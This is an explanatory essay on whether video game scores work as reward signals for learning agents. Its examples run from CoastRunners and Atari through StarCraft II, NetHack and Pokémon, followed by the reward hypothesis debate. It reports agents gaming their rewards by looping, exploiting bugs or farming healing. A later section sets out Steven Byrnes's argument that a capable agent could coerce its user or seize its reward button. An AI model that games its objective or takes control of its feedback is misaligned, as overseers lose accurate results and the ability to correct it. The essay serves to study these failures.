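# Can a Game's Score Serve as a Learning Agent's Objective? What Human Players Use Instead

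## Scores, rewards and goals

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's points as its reward. The program circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

Researchers have used video games to train and test learning programs for well over a decade. The games challenge people, a computer can play them thousands of times, and most older ones keep a running score that a program can read. The score is a convenient objective, but researchers disagree about whether it is a good one. They also disagree about what guides people when they learn the same games, since many players hardly look at the score. To follow either dispute, readers need to distinguish the score on the screen, the condition for winning or finishing, the reward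 that a learning program receives, and the goal that whoever set the task had in mind.

### Four things in one game

Super Mario Bros. (Nintendo, 1985) has all four. The player steers Mario from left to right, over pits and past enemies, to a flagpole at the end of each ordinary level, and rescues a princess in the last castle.

The score is the number of points at the top of the screen. According to Super Mario Wiki's *Point*, Mario earns 50 points for breaking a brick, 200 for a coin and 1,000 for a power-up such as a mushroom. Grabbing the flagpole earns between 100 and 5,000, depending on how high he jumps, and except in castles, each second left on the clock earns another 50. Players therefore earn some points for finishing a level and for finishing it fast, but they can earn the rest by hitting and collecting things, whether or not they finish.

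Mario completes a level by reaching the flagpole or, in a castle, getting past the boss, regardless of his score. *The Lowest Possible Score in Super Mario Bros* explains that a careful player who stomps on nothing and collects nothing can rescue the princess with only 500 points. Five players on TASVideos, a site for runs that people put together frame by frame with software tools, finished the same game after earning nearly ten million. They had Mario stomp on a turtle shell in a loop, for minutes at a time, until the counter passed its limit and rolled over to 000000.

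The reward is a different number again, and whoever trains the program chooses it. One free package for training agents on the game is PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, which Christian Kauten wrote in 2018 (PyPI is the public index of software in the Python language). Its reward at each step is

r = v + c + d

Here v is the distance Mario has moved to the right since the last step, negative if he has moved left. c is the change in the game clock, which is zero or negative because the clock counts down. d is −15 if Mario has just died and 0 otherwise. If he moves three units to the right while the clock drops by one, the reward is 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. The game's score is not part of the reward. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario*, a variant for research on tasks with several objectives, has five separate rewards for the same game: progress, time, death, coins and enemies.

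The intended goal is what the person who sets the task wants done, whether or not anything measures it. Kauten assumed the objective was to move as far right as possible, as fast as possible, without dying. Most players would probably say they want to reach the end of the level. Distance to the right is a proxy for that goal, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. It is a decent proxy, but the way around an obstacle sometimes leads left, and the agent then loses reward for taking it.

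### How a program learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a stream of numbers called rewards. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state. In Mario's case, the state is where he is and what is near him. The agent then picks an action, such as pressing the jump button. The game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Formally, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

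The agent's task is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time, and most researchers count later rewards for less than earlier ones. They write the total, the discounted return, as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher sets. Suppose one route through a level brings rewards of 2, 2 and 2 over three steps, and another brings 0, 0 and 7. With γ = 0.9 the first route has a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 and the second a return of 0.81 × 7 = 5.67, so the agent does better to wait for the 7. With γ = 0.5 the returns are 3.5 and 1.75, and the agent does better to take the small rewards now. The same game with the same rewards can thus have a different best policy, depending on a setting that no player ever sees.

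Many agents learn by estimating the return that will follow each action in each state. After each step, the agent adds the reward it just received to γ times its best estimate for the new state, then moves the old estimate part of the way toward that sum. If the old estimate was 5, the reward 2 and the best next estimate 4, then with γ = 0.9 the sum is 5.6, and the estimate rises a little. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another, so its policy improves as the estimates improve.

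A person who wants the agent to reach the flagpole or rescue the princess has to convey that through the rewards or other choices in setting up the task, because neither goal is part of this procedure.

### An Atari game as a training task

Much of the research on games and learning uses the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents software that turns the console's games into reinforcement learning tasks. The agent sees the screen, a grid of 160 by 210 coloured pixels, and chooses among 18 actions, one for each joystick position with or without the fire button. The game runs at 60 frames a second. The agent also receives a signal when the game ends.

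The software typically calculates the reward by subtracting the previous frame's score from the current one. If the score reads 0, 0, 50, 50 and 80 on successive frames, the rewards are 0, 50, 0 and 30, which add up to the final score of 80. This holds for every game that starts from zero, because the intermediate scores cancel out. An agent that maximises the plain sum of these rewards therefore maximises the score. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) reflects the confidence of that period in saying that most Atari games present a score that "can be interpreted as a reward without issue". It adds that later consoles moved away from scores.

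In practice agents seldom maximise the plain sum. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes two common departures, discounting and clipping. Researchers judge an agent by its undiscounted score but train it on the discounted return, because agents generally score higher that way. Points run into the thousands in some games and single figures in others, so many researchers clip rewards in order to use the same settings for every game. They keep only the sign of each reward, so that every gain becomes 1 and every loss −1. After clipping, two gains of 10 points count for twice as much as one gain of 1,000, even though they add far less to the score.

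The score and the reward can also be confused more literally, because the score's digits are part of the picture the agent sees. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) studied programs that learn to predict the reward from the screen. It found that in Seaquest, a submarine game, such a predictor could rely on whether the score's pixels changed, without reading the digits. When the score was removed, its predictions became noisy. A predictor for the bat-and-ball game Breakout gave the same output with or without the score, so the problem depends on the game. The paper advises researchers to remove the score from the screen when they test how well a program can learn a reward.

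### Measuring a program against a person

Raw scores do not compare across games. The standard reference figures, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints, put a professional player's average in Breakout at 30.5. Random button-pressing in Ms. Pac-Man earns 307.3. Researchers therefore rescale each result with the human-normalised score, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) gives as

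human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

where the three terms are the scores of the agent, of a program that acts at random, and of a human player on the same game. Random play comes out at 0 and the human at 1.

In the action game H.E.R.O., Bellemare and colleagues recorded 712 points for random play, 6,087 for a person who had never played Atari games before, and 6,459 for their best learning program. On a scale where random play is 0 and that person is 1, the program gets (6,459 − 712) / (6,087 − 712) = 1.07, slightly better than the human. A separate set of figures gives 1,027 points for random play and an average of 30,826.4 for the professional, which would put the program at about 0.18. The two sets come from different test conditions, so the comparison is rough, but it is clear enough that whether a program reaches "human level" depends heavily on which person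 it is compared with.

A value of 1 also does not mean that the program plays as a person does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made easier versions of Atari games and tested them on trained agents and, for 15 of the games, on 128 people. The people practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes before their play counted. They coped with the changes far better than the agents, whose scores fell sharply. In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, and agents had learned to place their own paddle by watching the opponent's. Their scores did not reveal this until the experimenters hid the opponent or changed how it moved, and the agents played worse.

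### Three questions about a score

The question "Can the score be the objective?" combines three others. Does the score rank outcomes as the person who set the task would? Does a learner who follows it get better at a reasonable pace? Do people themselves pursue it or learn from it? The answer can be yes to one and no to another, and people arguing about scores often go wrong by using evidence about one question to answer a different one.

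We can check a score's ranking without a learner by taking two finished games and seeing whether the one the task-setter would prefer has the higher score. In Super Mario Bros. it may not, because a player who farms a shell for points and then falls into a pit outscores one who rescues the princess with 500 points. OpenAI made an assumption about ranking when it expected the CoastRunners score to reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Machado and colleagues noted that in some Atari games an agent can maximise its score by looping through small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the main goal. Scores in other games are much better at ranking. In Freeway, the player's goal is to get a chicken across a busy road, and each crossing earns a point.

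Freeway's score, though, gives a learning agent little to learn from. Random play earns 0.0 points on average, against 29.6 for the professional, because a chicken that wanders at random almost never gets across. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it arrives rarely, and only after a long run of the right actions. Under the learning rule above, if every estimate starts at zero and every reward is zero, the sum after each step is also zero, so the agent has nothing to correct. Tennis poses a different problem, because winning a point takes fairly elaborate play while losing one is easy. Bellemare and colleagues found that a program that took no action did better than their learning programs, since a player who never serves never loses a point.

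Even frequent points can be poor feedback for a learning agent. Ms. Pac-Man awards points for every pellet, yet early agents got only a fraction of a human score. Microsoft Research attributed this to the difference between a performance objective, which specifies the behaviour that people want, and a training objective, which supplies the feedback that changes the agent. One reward function often serves as both, and it may specify the behaviour well but provide poor feedback. The researchers split the game's reward among about 160 small learners per maze, one for each pellet, ghost and fruit, and combined their ratings of the possible moves to choose each one. That agent reached 999,990 points, the most the counter can show. The researchers still measured success by the score, but they had changed the feedback. CoastRunners had the opposite problem, because the agent learned very well from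 the points but learned behaviour that people didn't want.

Results about agents can't settle how people use a score. Bellemare and colleagues cautioned that "humans often play games without seeking to maximize score", but they did not present this as a finding. Super Mario Wiki describes points in many Mario games as largely aesthetic, and Nintendo left them out of Super Mario Bros. Wonder. Yet some players do pursue points. *The Lowest Possible Score in Super Mario Bros* recounts how its writer, as a child, left a console running for three days to make the counter roll over.

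People can also learn from a score they are not trying to raise. A newcomer who sees the counter jump when Mario touches a coin learns that coins are good in this game, even if she only wants to reach the flagpole. If the person who set the human reference score was not playing for points, a program that beats that score has outperformed the person at something they were not trying to do.

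## The case for using the score as the objective

A game's score appeals to researchers partly because they did not write it. When Bellemare and colleagues proposed Atari games as a test for learning programs, they wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems an agent might meet in practice, and made by an independent party and therefore "free of experimenter's bias". Atari's designers were trying to challenge and entertain people, whereas researchers had designed most of the tasks in earlier competitions, and those tasks tended to follow whatever the field was already working on.

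A researcher who writes her own reward can keep adjusting it until her method works, and then report success at a task she has shaped to suit it. She can't do this if she uses the game's score unchanged, because the game's designers decided what earns points. Someone still has to write a little code for each game to read the score and detect when the game ends.

Having many independent games also allowed a stricter test. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their programs on five games and then ran them on 50 others, drawn at random from a list of eligible titles. One program, designed to pick out the objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games and much worse on the rest. Learning programs beat random or near-constant button-pressing in 40 of the 55 games.

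### What agents trained on the score achieved

Results soon improved with the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind presented in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Its core is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that training gradually corrects. The network takes in the last four frames of the game, shrunk and turned grey, and estimates the return for each available action. The agent stores its experiences and repeatedly draws random samples from them, adjusting the network for each sample by the usual learning rule.

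DQN received only the pixels, the reward, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions. With the same settings for seven games, it beat an expert human player on three: Breakout (168 points to 31), the racing game Enduro (470 to 368) and Pong (20 to −3). The human figures are medians after about two hours of practice. In the submarine game Seaquest, DQN scored only 1,705 points to the human's 28,010. The researchers thought such games were harder because they need a long-term strategy. Two years later, *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the method to 49 games and reported performance comparable to that of a professional games tester.

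The average hid some complete failures. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points, an improved DQN still scored 0 in 2016, against 4,753 for the human tester. No single agent passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set until 2020. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported that its agent passed it on 51 games within 5 billion frames and on the last, Skiing, after 78 billion, which is about 41 years of continuous play. In Skiing the agent learns its result only at the bottom of the hill, where five seconds are added for each missed gate, so it has to work out which of many earlier moves caused the penalties.

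Agent57 did not learn from the score alone. Its reward at each step was

reward = change in score + β × novelty

where novelty is a number that the agent computes for itself, higher when the screen is unlike what it has seen before, and β (beta) sets how much novelty counts. The agent trained 32 versions of its policy with different values of β and different discounts, from highly exploratory to purely points-seeking. A separate controller chose among them according to how many points each had been earning. The score therefore had the last word on which behaviour was best, but for games like Montezuma's Revenge it was too sparse to teach the behaviour unaided.

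The game's reward and the novelty reward can also conflict. Badia and colleagues built a small room, empty except for one coin worth a reward of 1, and ended the episode when the agent took the coin. The best policy for the coin's reward alone is to walk straight to it, but if novelty is weighted heavily enough, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit every other square.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which learns its own model of how a game unfolds and uses it to look ahead before each move. MuZero set a new record on Atari and also played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. In a comparison by Badia and colleagues, its average human-normalised score was about 57, where 1 is the human benchmark. But it passed that benchmark in only 51 of the 57 Atari games, and in the treasure-hunting game Venture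 it did no better than random play.

Later agents needed far less practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME, a successor to Agent57, averaged 861,780 points in the action game Asterix after 200 million frames, where Agent57 had reached 763,477 after 90 billion. Even 200 million frames is more than 900 hours of play, far longer than people take to become competent.

This record shows that a general learning method, given little besides points, can become very good at getting points across dozens of games that nobody designed for it. But because the researchers also measured success in points, we can't tell from it whether a higher score means an outcome the task-setter would prefer.

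### What clipping did to the objective

The agents' success is also weaker evidence for using the raw score as the objective than it looks. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that many agents "do not directly optimize the true objective that they are evaluated against".

In DQN, the main example, Mnih and colleagues clipped every gain in score to 1 and every loss to −1 during training, because larger rewards produce larger corrections to the network. They acknowledged the drawback that the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude".

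An agent with clipped rewards maximises how often it scores, whatever each event is worth, so it can favour the option that earns fewer points. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) lists the values in Ms. Pac-Man as 25 points for a pellet and 100 or more for a ghost, up to 1,600. Suppose the agent has time either to eat ten pellets or to catch one ghost worth 1,600. The pellets would add only 250 points to the score, but after clipping they would give the agent a total reward of 10, compared with 1 for the ghost.

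Simply switching clipping off did not work. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the typical size of a correction then varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single setting could suit them all. Their solution, Pop-Art, keeps a running average and spread of the values the network is trying to predict, and rescales those values to a standard size. Each time the scale changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions, converted back into points, stay exactly as they were. The agent can then learn from full rewards. They compared it with an otherwise similar agent that had clipped rewards, and the results went both ways:

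| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped rewards | Full rewards, with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with full rewards learned to hunt ghosts, and its human-normalised score rose from 0.36 to 0.70. In Time Pilot, a game of aerial combat, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and moves the player to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points over a whole game.

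So the agent that learned from the real points ended up with fewer points. Van Hasselt and colleagues blamed this partly on discounting. Both agents used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 per decision. At 15 decisions a second, the usual rate in such experiments, a reward 12 seconds away counts for only about a sixth of its value (0.99 to the power of 180 is 0.16). The agent took the big reward nearby and gave too little weight to the rest of the game.

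The agent with full rewards did at least as well as the one with clipped rewards in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was close to zero. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) found something similar for a single agent that learned all 57 games together, whose median was 110% of the human score with clipping and 101% without. Clipping works well because counting rewards regardless of their size suits the design of many Atari games, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes. Van Hasselt and colleagues objected that clipping therefore brings in knowledge about Atari that would not carry over to other tasks.

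Several later agents, including Agent57, compress the values that the network learns instead of clipping rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A large return still counts for more than a small one, but the gap is smaller than the difference in points.

### The reward hypothesis

Some researchers also defend reward on more general grounds. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. He called this the reward hypothesis. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed that intelligence itself "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". The Next Web's *Reinforcement learning* (2022) illustrates the idea with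 a squirrel that develops its mental abilities as it searches for nuts, and notes that some scientists dismissed the claim.

Both proposals concern reward in general, not the points on a screen. If the reward hypothesis is true, a person who wants Mario to rescue the princess has a goal that amounts to maximising some reward, perhaps 1 for the rescue and 0 for everything else. The points for bricks and coins are a different reward and correspond to a different goal. So someone can accept the reward hypothesis and still think the score of Super Mario Bros. is a poor objective.

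Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, remarks. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, made this precise. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything that the agent observes and does, in order. Because luck plays a part, the preferences also have to cover gambles between histories. They then proved that a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

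- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. She is never simply unable to compare them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
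- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two different histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a fixed factor, which depends on that step and not on what follows.

The first four are the standard conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to show when a person's preferences can be written as numbers. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, and it brings in rewards and discounting. With all five in place, the value of a history that begins with step t and continues as h is

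u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for that step and γ(t) is its discount, a number from 0 to 1 that may differ from one step to the next. This is the discounted return again, except that the discount is now part of the goal and no longer a setting that the researcher picks for convenience.

Ordinary-looking goals can break the conditions. Suppose a player wants as many points as possible but would not accept any extra risk of failing to finish the level. Let A be finishing with 10,000 points, B finishing with 500, and C not finishing. Her preferences violate continuity because no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, and A for certain is better than B. In practice, a very large bonus for finishing would come close to matching her preferences, but not exactly.

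Goals with a limit attached can violate independence, as in this game example adapted from an abstract one by Bowling and colleagues. Suppose the goal is to score as much as possible while losing no more than one life per game on average. A careful style earns 100 points and loses no lives, while a reckless one earns 300 points and loses two lives. The careful style is better because the reckless one breaks the limit. Now mix each style half and half with standing still, which earns no points and loses no lives. The careful mixture averages 50 points. The reckless mixture averages 150 points and one lost life, which is within the limit, so it is now the better choice. Mixing both styles with the same alternative has reversed the preference between them, which violates independence.

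The fifth condition fails when the value of an action depends on what came before. No reward based only on the latest step (a Markov reward) can express the goal of leaving each room by the opposite door from the last one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that such tasks exist. The designer can often fix this by adding the relevant history, in this case the last door used, to the description of the situation. Goals whose parts the person cannot weigh against each other are harder to fix. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to leave such goals out.

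The conditions seem easy to meet for most things that people want from an agent in a game, such as finishing quickly or winning often. They also cover the case where a designer has the goal and a separate agent does the learning. Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for constructing the reward, but the person whose goal it is must first supply her preferences, including the odds at which she would be indifferent between one outcome and a gamble on two others. The theorem gives no reason to expect that a game's designers have already expressed those preferences as points.

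### Rewards from the world, corrected by users

In the most recent version of the case, the agent still maximises an objective, but that objective is no longer a fixed score. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI has so far depended on data produced by people, and that the next generation of agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. Outside a game, such agents need a substitute for the score.

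They propose building the reward from things that can be measured. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) lists costs, error rates, sales, exam results and health metrics among the candidates. If a user wants to get fit, a health assistant could combine that aim with her vital signs into one reward, and adjust the mixture as she reports her progress. If she complains of exhaustion, sleep might count for more. TechTalks also quotes the reason for expecting so much from simple rewards, that even a simple goal in a complex environment may demand "a wide variety of skills".

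A reward that the user can change is an improvement on a game's score, because she can close a loophole when she notices it. The makers of CoastRunners set its points once, so an agent that found a loophole could keep using it.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, objected that this stops working once the agent is capable enough. An assistant rewarded for its user's fitness could force her to exercise forever by threatening to kill her, and her measurements would look excellent. The agent would be getting reward exactly as the reward function specifies, so it would not have misunderstood its training. User feedback offers protection only while the agent cannot control the user or the feedback. Byrnes expected developers to keep correcting the faults they could see, including the cheating that people had noticed in models such as OpenAI's o3. He was worried about later systems that get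 nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning.

One reply was that reward hacking, in which an agent gains reward without achieving the intended goal, might be self-limiting because it also makes the agent less useful. If a system trained to do research learns to write papers that look good but are wrong, its developers cannot get much further until they learn to specify what they want. On this view, they would have to solve much of the safety problem to build very capable agents.

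Byrnes disagreed. He said developers could give people a button that delivers the reward and tell them to press it only once they were sure the work had succeeded. The rewards would be sparse, but he thought any very capable agent would have to cope with sparse rewards anyway. He argued that such an agent could be highly profitable in the short term, but that the arrangement would work only until the agent could seize the button.

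His critic answered that having people check everything would remove most of the benefit of automation, and that the agent could not safely improve beyond what an expert can judge. They disagree about whether careful human judgement is a practical source of reward. The question never came up in Atari games because the console calculated the score automatically, using almost no resources.

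## The case that the score is only a stand-in for the goal

The OpenAI team that trained an agent on CoastRunners did not expect it to drive in circles. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who described the experiment in December 2016, wrote that most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets laid out along the course, not for progress around it. The team assumed the score would still reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

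The agent circled three targets in the lagoon. The targets reappear a while after a boat knocks them over, and the agent learned to reach each one just as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and it never finished the race. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

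The team's assumption may well have been true of people. Someone trying to finish the race passes targets on the way, so better racers probably do score more. But that holds only if the player already wants to finish, and nothing in the agent's reward encouraged finishing.

Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. The agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. People could rate its attempts, and a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, which would favour finishing because that is usually the aim of a racing game. They thought this last approach was closest to how a person would approach the game, but they saw two ways it could fail. An agent that had learned from many racing games that leaving the road carries only a small penalty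 might treat it as equally minor in a new setting where the stakes were much higher. And if a neural network supplied the inferred reward, it might give high ratings to strange situations that match no sensible goal.

### Maximising the exact score

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) selected game-playing neural networks on total points, without the clipping and discounting usually applied to agents' rewards. Clipping and discounting therefore cannot explain any behaviour like this in their agents. In each round, their program made 798 copies of a network with small random changes, had every copy play the game, and combined the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next network.

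In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and finishes a level by changing the colour of each one. One trained agent collected some points and then stopped making progress on the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating the cycle.

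Another agent finished the first level and then began jumping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The cubes started to blink, the game did not move on to the next level, and the agent gained close to a million points before time ran out. It had found a bug that the researchers could not explain. In 22 of 30 test games, it failed to exploit the bug and got a low score, but its average was still 263,242, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the agents from the two other training runs.

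The designers of CoastRunners meant its targets to be worth points each time they reappeared, but a score can fail to express even what a game's own designers wanted. Q*bert can award a million points for jumping about on a finished level, which nobody intended. An agent that maximises the score exactly will exploit such a mistake.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw milder versions in other games. In Space Invaders, their best agent hit the occasional mothership every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that makes the player invincible, then went to where enemies appear to collect points for killing them. It could not detect when the invincibility ran out. The researchers attributed this behaviour to leaving rewards unclipped, which drew the agents towards the largest rewards, sometimes at the expense of the main objective.

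### Points for the means of winning

StarCraft II allows a more direct comparison, because researchers trained the same kinds of agent on its score and on winning. Players of this war game mine resources, construct buildings, raise an army and win by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) offered two rewards in *StarCraft II*. One was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, which they called the reward they really cared about. The other was the change in the score that Blizzard, the game's maker, shows players at the end. That score adds up a player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings, so it rises as the player mines and falls when the player loses units or buildings. It correlates to some extent with winning.

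Spending resources doesn't change the score, so a player who turns minerals into soldiers gains no points and may lose some when the soldiers die, even though nobody can win without an army. Most of the agents trained on the score learned to leave their first workers mining and build nothing else.

The agents trained on the result played the game's easiest computer opponent, and a game counted as a tie after 30 minutes. The best of them avoided constant defeat by using its faction's special ability to lift its buildings off the ground and move them out of reach. No agent learned to win a single game, whether it was trained on the result or the score.

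These are different failures. The score-trained agents did well on a measure that left out what mattered. The agent with the floating buildings was right to prefer a tie to a loss. Its reward ranked the outcomes correctly but gave it no information about winning until after its first win.

A later paper, *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), used agents that divided the game into larger decisions. A reward for winning worked about as well as a hand-written one against weak opponents, but relatively poorly against the seventh of the game's ten difficulty levels. The paper also reports that score and win rate sometimes diverged, especially against weak opponents, because an agent raising its score could miss the best moment to attack.

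### When people optimise the score

In the dungeon game NetHack, human engineers put the score ahead of the goal. A player has to descend through around 50 levels of monsters, retrieve an amulet and carry it back out, which can take hundreds of thousands of moves, and a single death ends the game. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to write or train a program that could win. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins and then by median score, but no program came close to winning, so the score decided the prizes.

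The organisers knew the score did not directly measure progress, but they thought better play generally earned higher scores. In a sample of 20,000 winning games, human players averaged 6.98 million points. However, a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts deliberately try to win with as few as possible.

In response to the ranking, some competing teams kept their characters on the top level of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous, although characters who don't explore easily run out of food and many starved. Some programs ended a game once they had enough points, to save time for the remaining games. The winning program had a median score of 5,300, only a little above what players consider a beginner's score. Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had raised their scores "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon" and called for a better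 measure.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) used records of human play to measure progress in a dungeon game, part of *BALROG*, a set of games for testing language models. For each dungeon level, they calculated how often people who got that far went on to win. They did the same for each experience level, which rises as a character becomes stronger. A program's progress is the higher of the percentages for the two levels it reaches. If 2% of people who reach its dungeon level go on to win, and 3% of those who reach its experience level do, its progress is 3%. The best language model they tested reached about 1.6%.

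This measure is also a proxy. People who reach the tenth level are usually strong enough to survive there, but a program that ran straight down the stairs would get the same credit without being any closer to winning.

The score also has some use as a reward, at least for beginners. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play NetHack with the change in score as the reward. One model chose from a library of ready-made skills, such as exploring or fighting. Training raised its average score from 216 to 675, its progress on the BALROG measure from 1.5% to 4.4%, and the depth it reached from level 2.5 to 5.5.

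When the same model had to choose single game commands instead, training multiplied its score by nine, from 36 to 335, but the average dungeon level it reached rose only from 1.2 to 1.5. The trained model scored more points than the untrained model with the skill library but did not get as deep into the dungeon.

### Writing a reward for a game without one

In Pokémon Red, a role-playing game from 1996, there is no running score to use. The player catches and trains creatures called Pokémon, fights other trainers, including the leaders of a series of gyms, and eventually faces the Champion. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent to complete roughly the first fifth of the story. They had to write the reward themselves, and it had four parts:

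- Events: 2 for each important battle or step in the story.
- Exploration: 0.005 for each new map square.
- Healing: 2.5 times the fraction of its health that a Pokémon regains.
- Levels: 0.5 × min(L, 22 + (L − 22)/4), where L is the sum of the levels of the agent's Pokémon. Each level beyond a total of 22 counts for only a quarter as much, to discourage endless training.

Each part of the reward is for something that helps a player get through the game. But healing a Pokémon from almost no health to full health earned nearly 2.5, more than winning an important battle, and the agent lost nothing when its Pokémon took damage. It could therefore gain reward by repeatedly letting its Pokémon get hurt and healing them.

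Agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur collected a reward each time it recovered health. Bulbasaur has a move that drains an opponent's health into its own, and the wild Zubats in a cave on the route have one too, so the two could drain each other almost indefinitely. These agents healed an average of 399 times per game, compared with 23 for skilled human players, and never reached the city beyond the cave. Some agents with other starting Pokémon fought wild creatures near home and went back to the player's mother, who heals their Pokémon for free.

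When the researchers removed the healing reward, agents that started with Bulbasaur reached the city in 26% of games. But the standard agent, which started with Squirtle, stopped visiting the centres where players heal their Pokémon. A player who loses a battle restarts from the last centre visited, so this agent had to walk all the way from home after each defeat. It beat the second gym leader in 7% of games, down from 27%, though results varied widely between training runs.

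The agent's behavior was just as sensitive to the size of the exploration reward. Without this reward, the agent stayed near its starting point and reached none of the milestones. When the reward was ten times larger, the agent avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking, and beat the first gym leader in only 4% of games.

Discounting caused another problem. When the agent could choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against the first gym leader. Charmander was one step closer, so the reward for picking a Pokémon came one step sooner. The gym leader was more than 3,000 steps away. With the agent's discount factor of 0.997 per step, a reward 3,000 steps away counts for about one eight-thousandth of its value, so Squirtle's later advantage hardly mattered.

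All 30 human playthroughs completed this part of the game, reaching the city in about 11,200 steps on average. The standard agent did not always reach it, and took about 25,300 steps when it did. Pleines and colleagues warned that refining the reward further could open up new loopholes. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) added mechanisms to stop agents from repeating actions in loops or pressing menu buttons endlessly, along with another detailed handmade reward. The agents' tasks were leaving the player's house, finding tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival.

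The Pokémon case weakens one possible excuse for the other cases, which is that commercial game designers chose their points to entertain people, without learning agents in mind. Pleines and colleagues designed their reward for an agent and knew what they wanted it to do, but the agent still farmed bats.

### Rewarding the win instead

One could reply that these are all faults of particular scores, and that they could be fixed by rewarding the win instead of the points. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, likewise place the fault in the specified reward, not the learning algorithm. They describe the rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners as badly designed shaping, meaning extra rewards along the way meant to help an agent learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form. They add that an exploited loophole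 is a good sign if one is only testing an algorithm, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the specified objective. But a strong algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, so mistakes in the reward matter more as agents improve.

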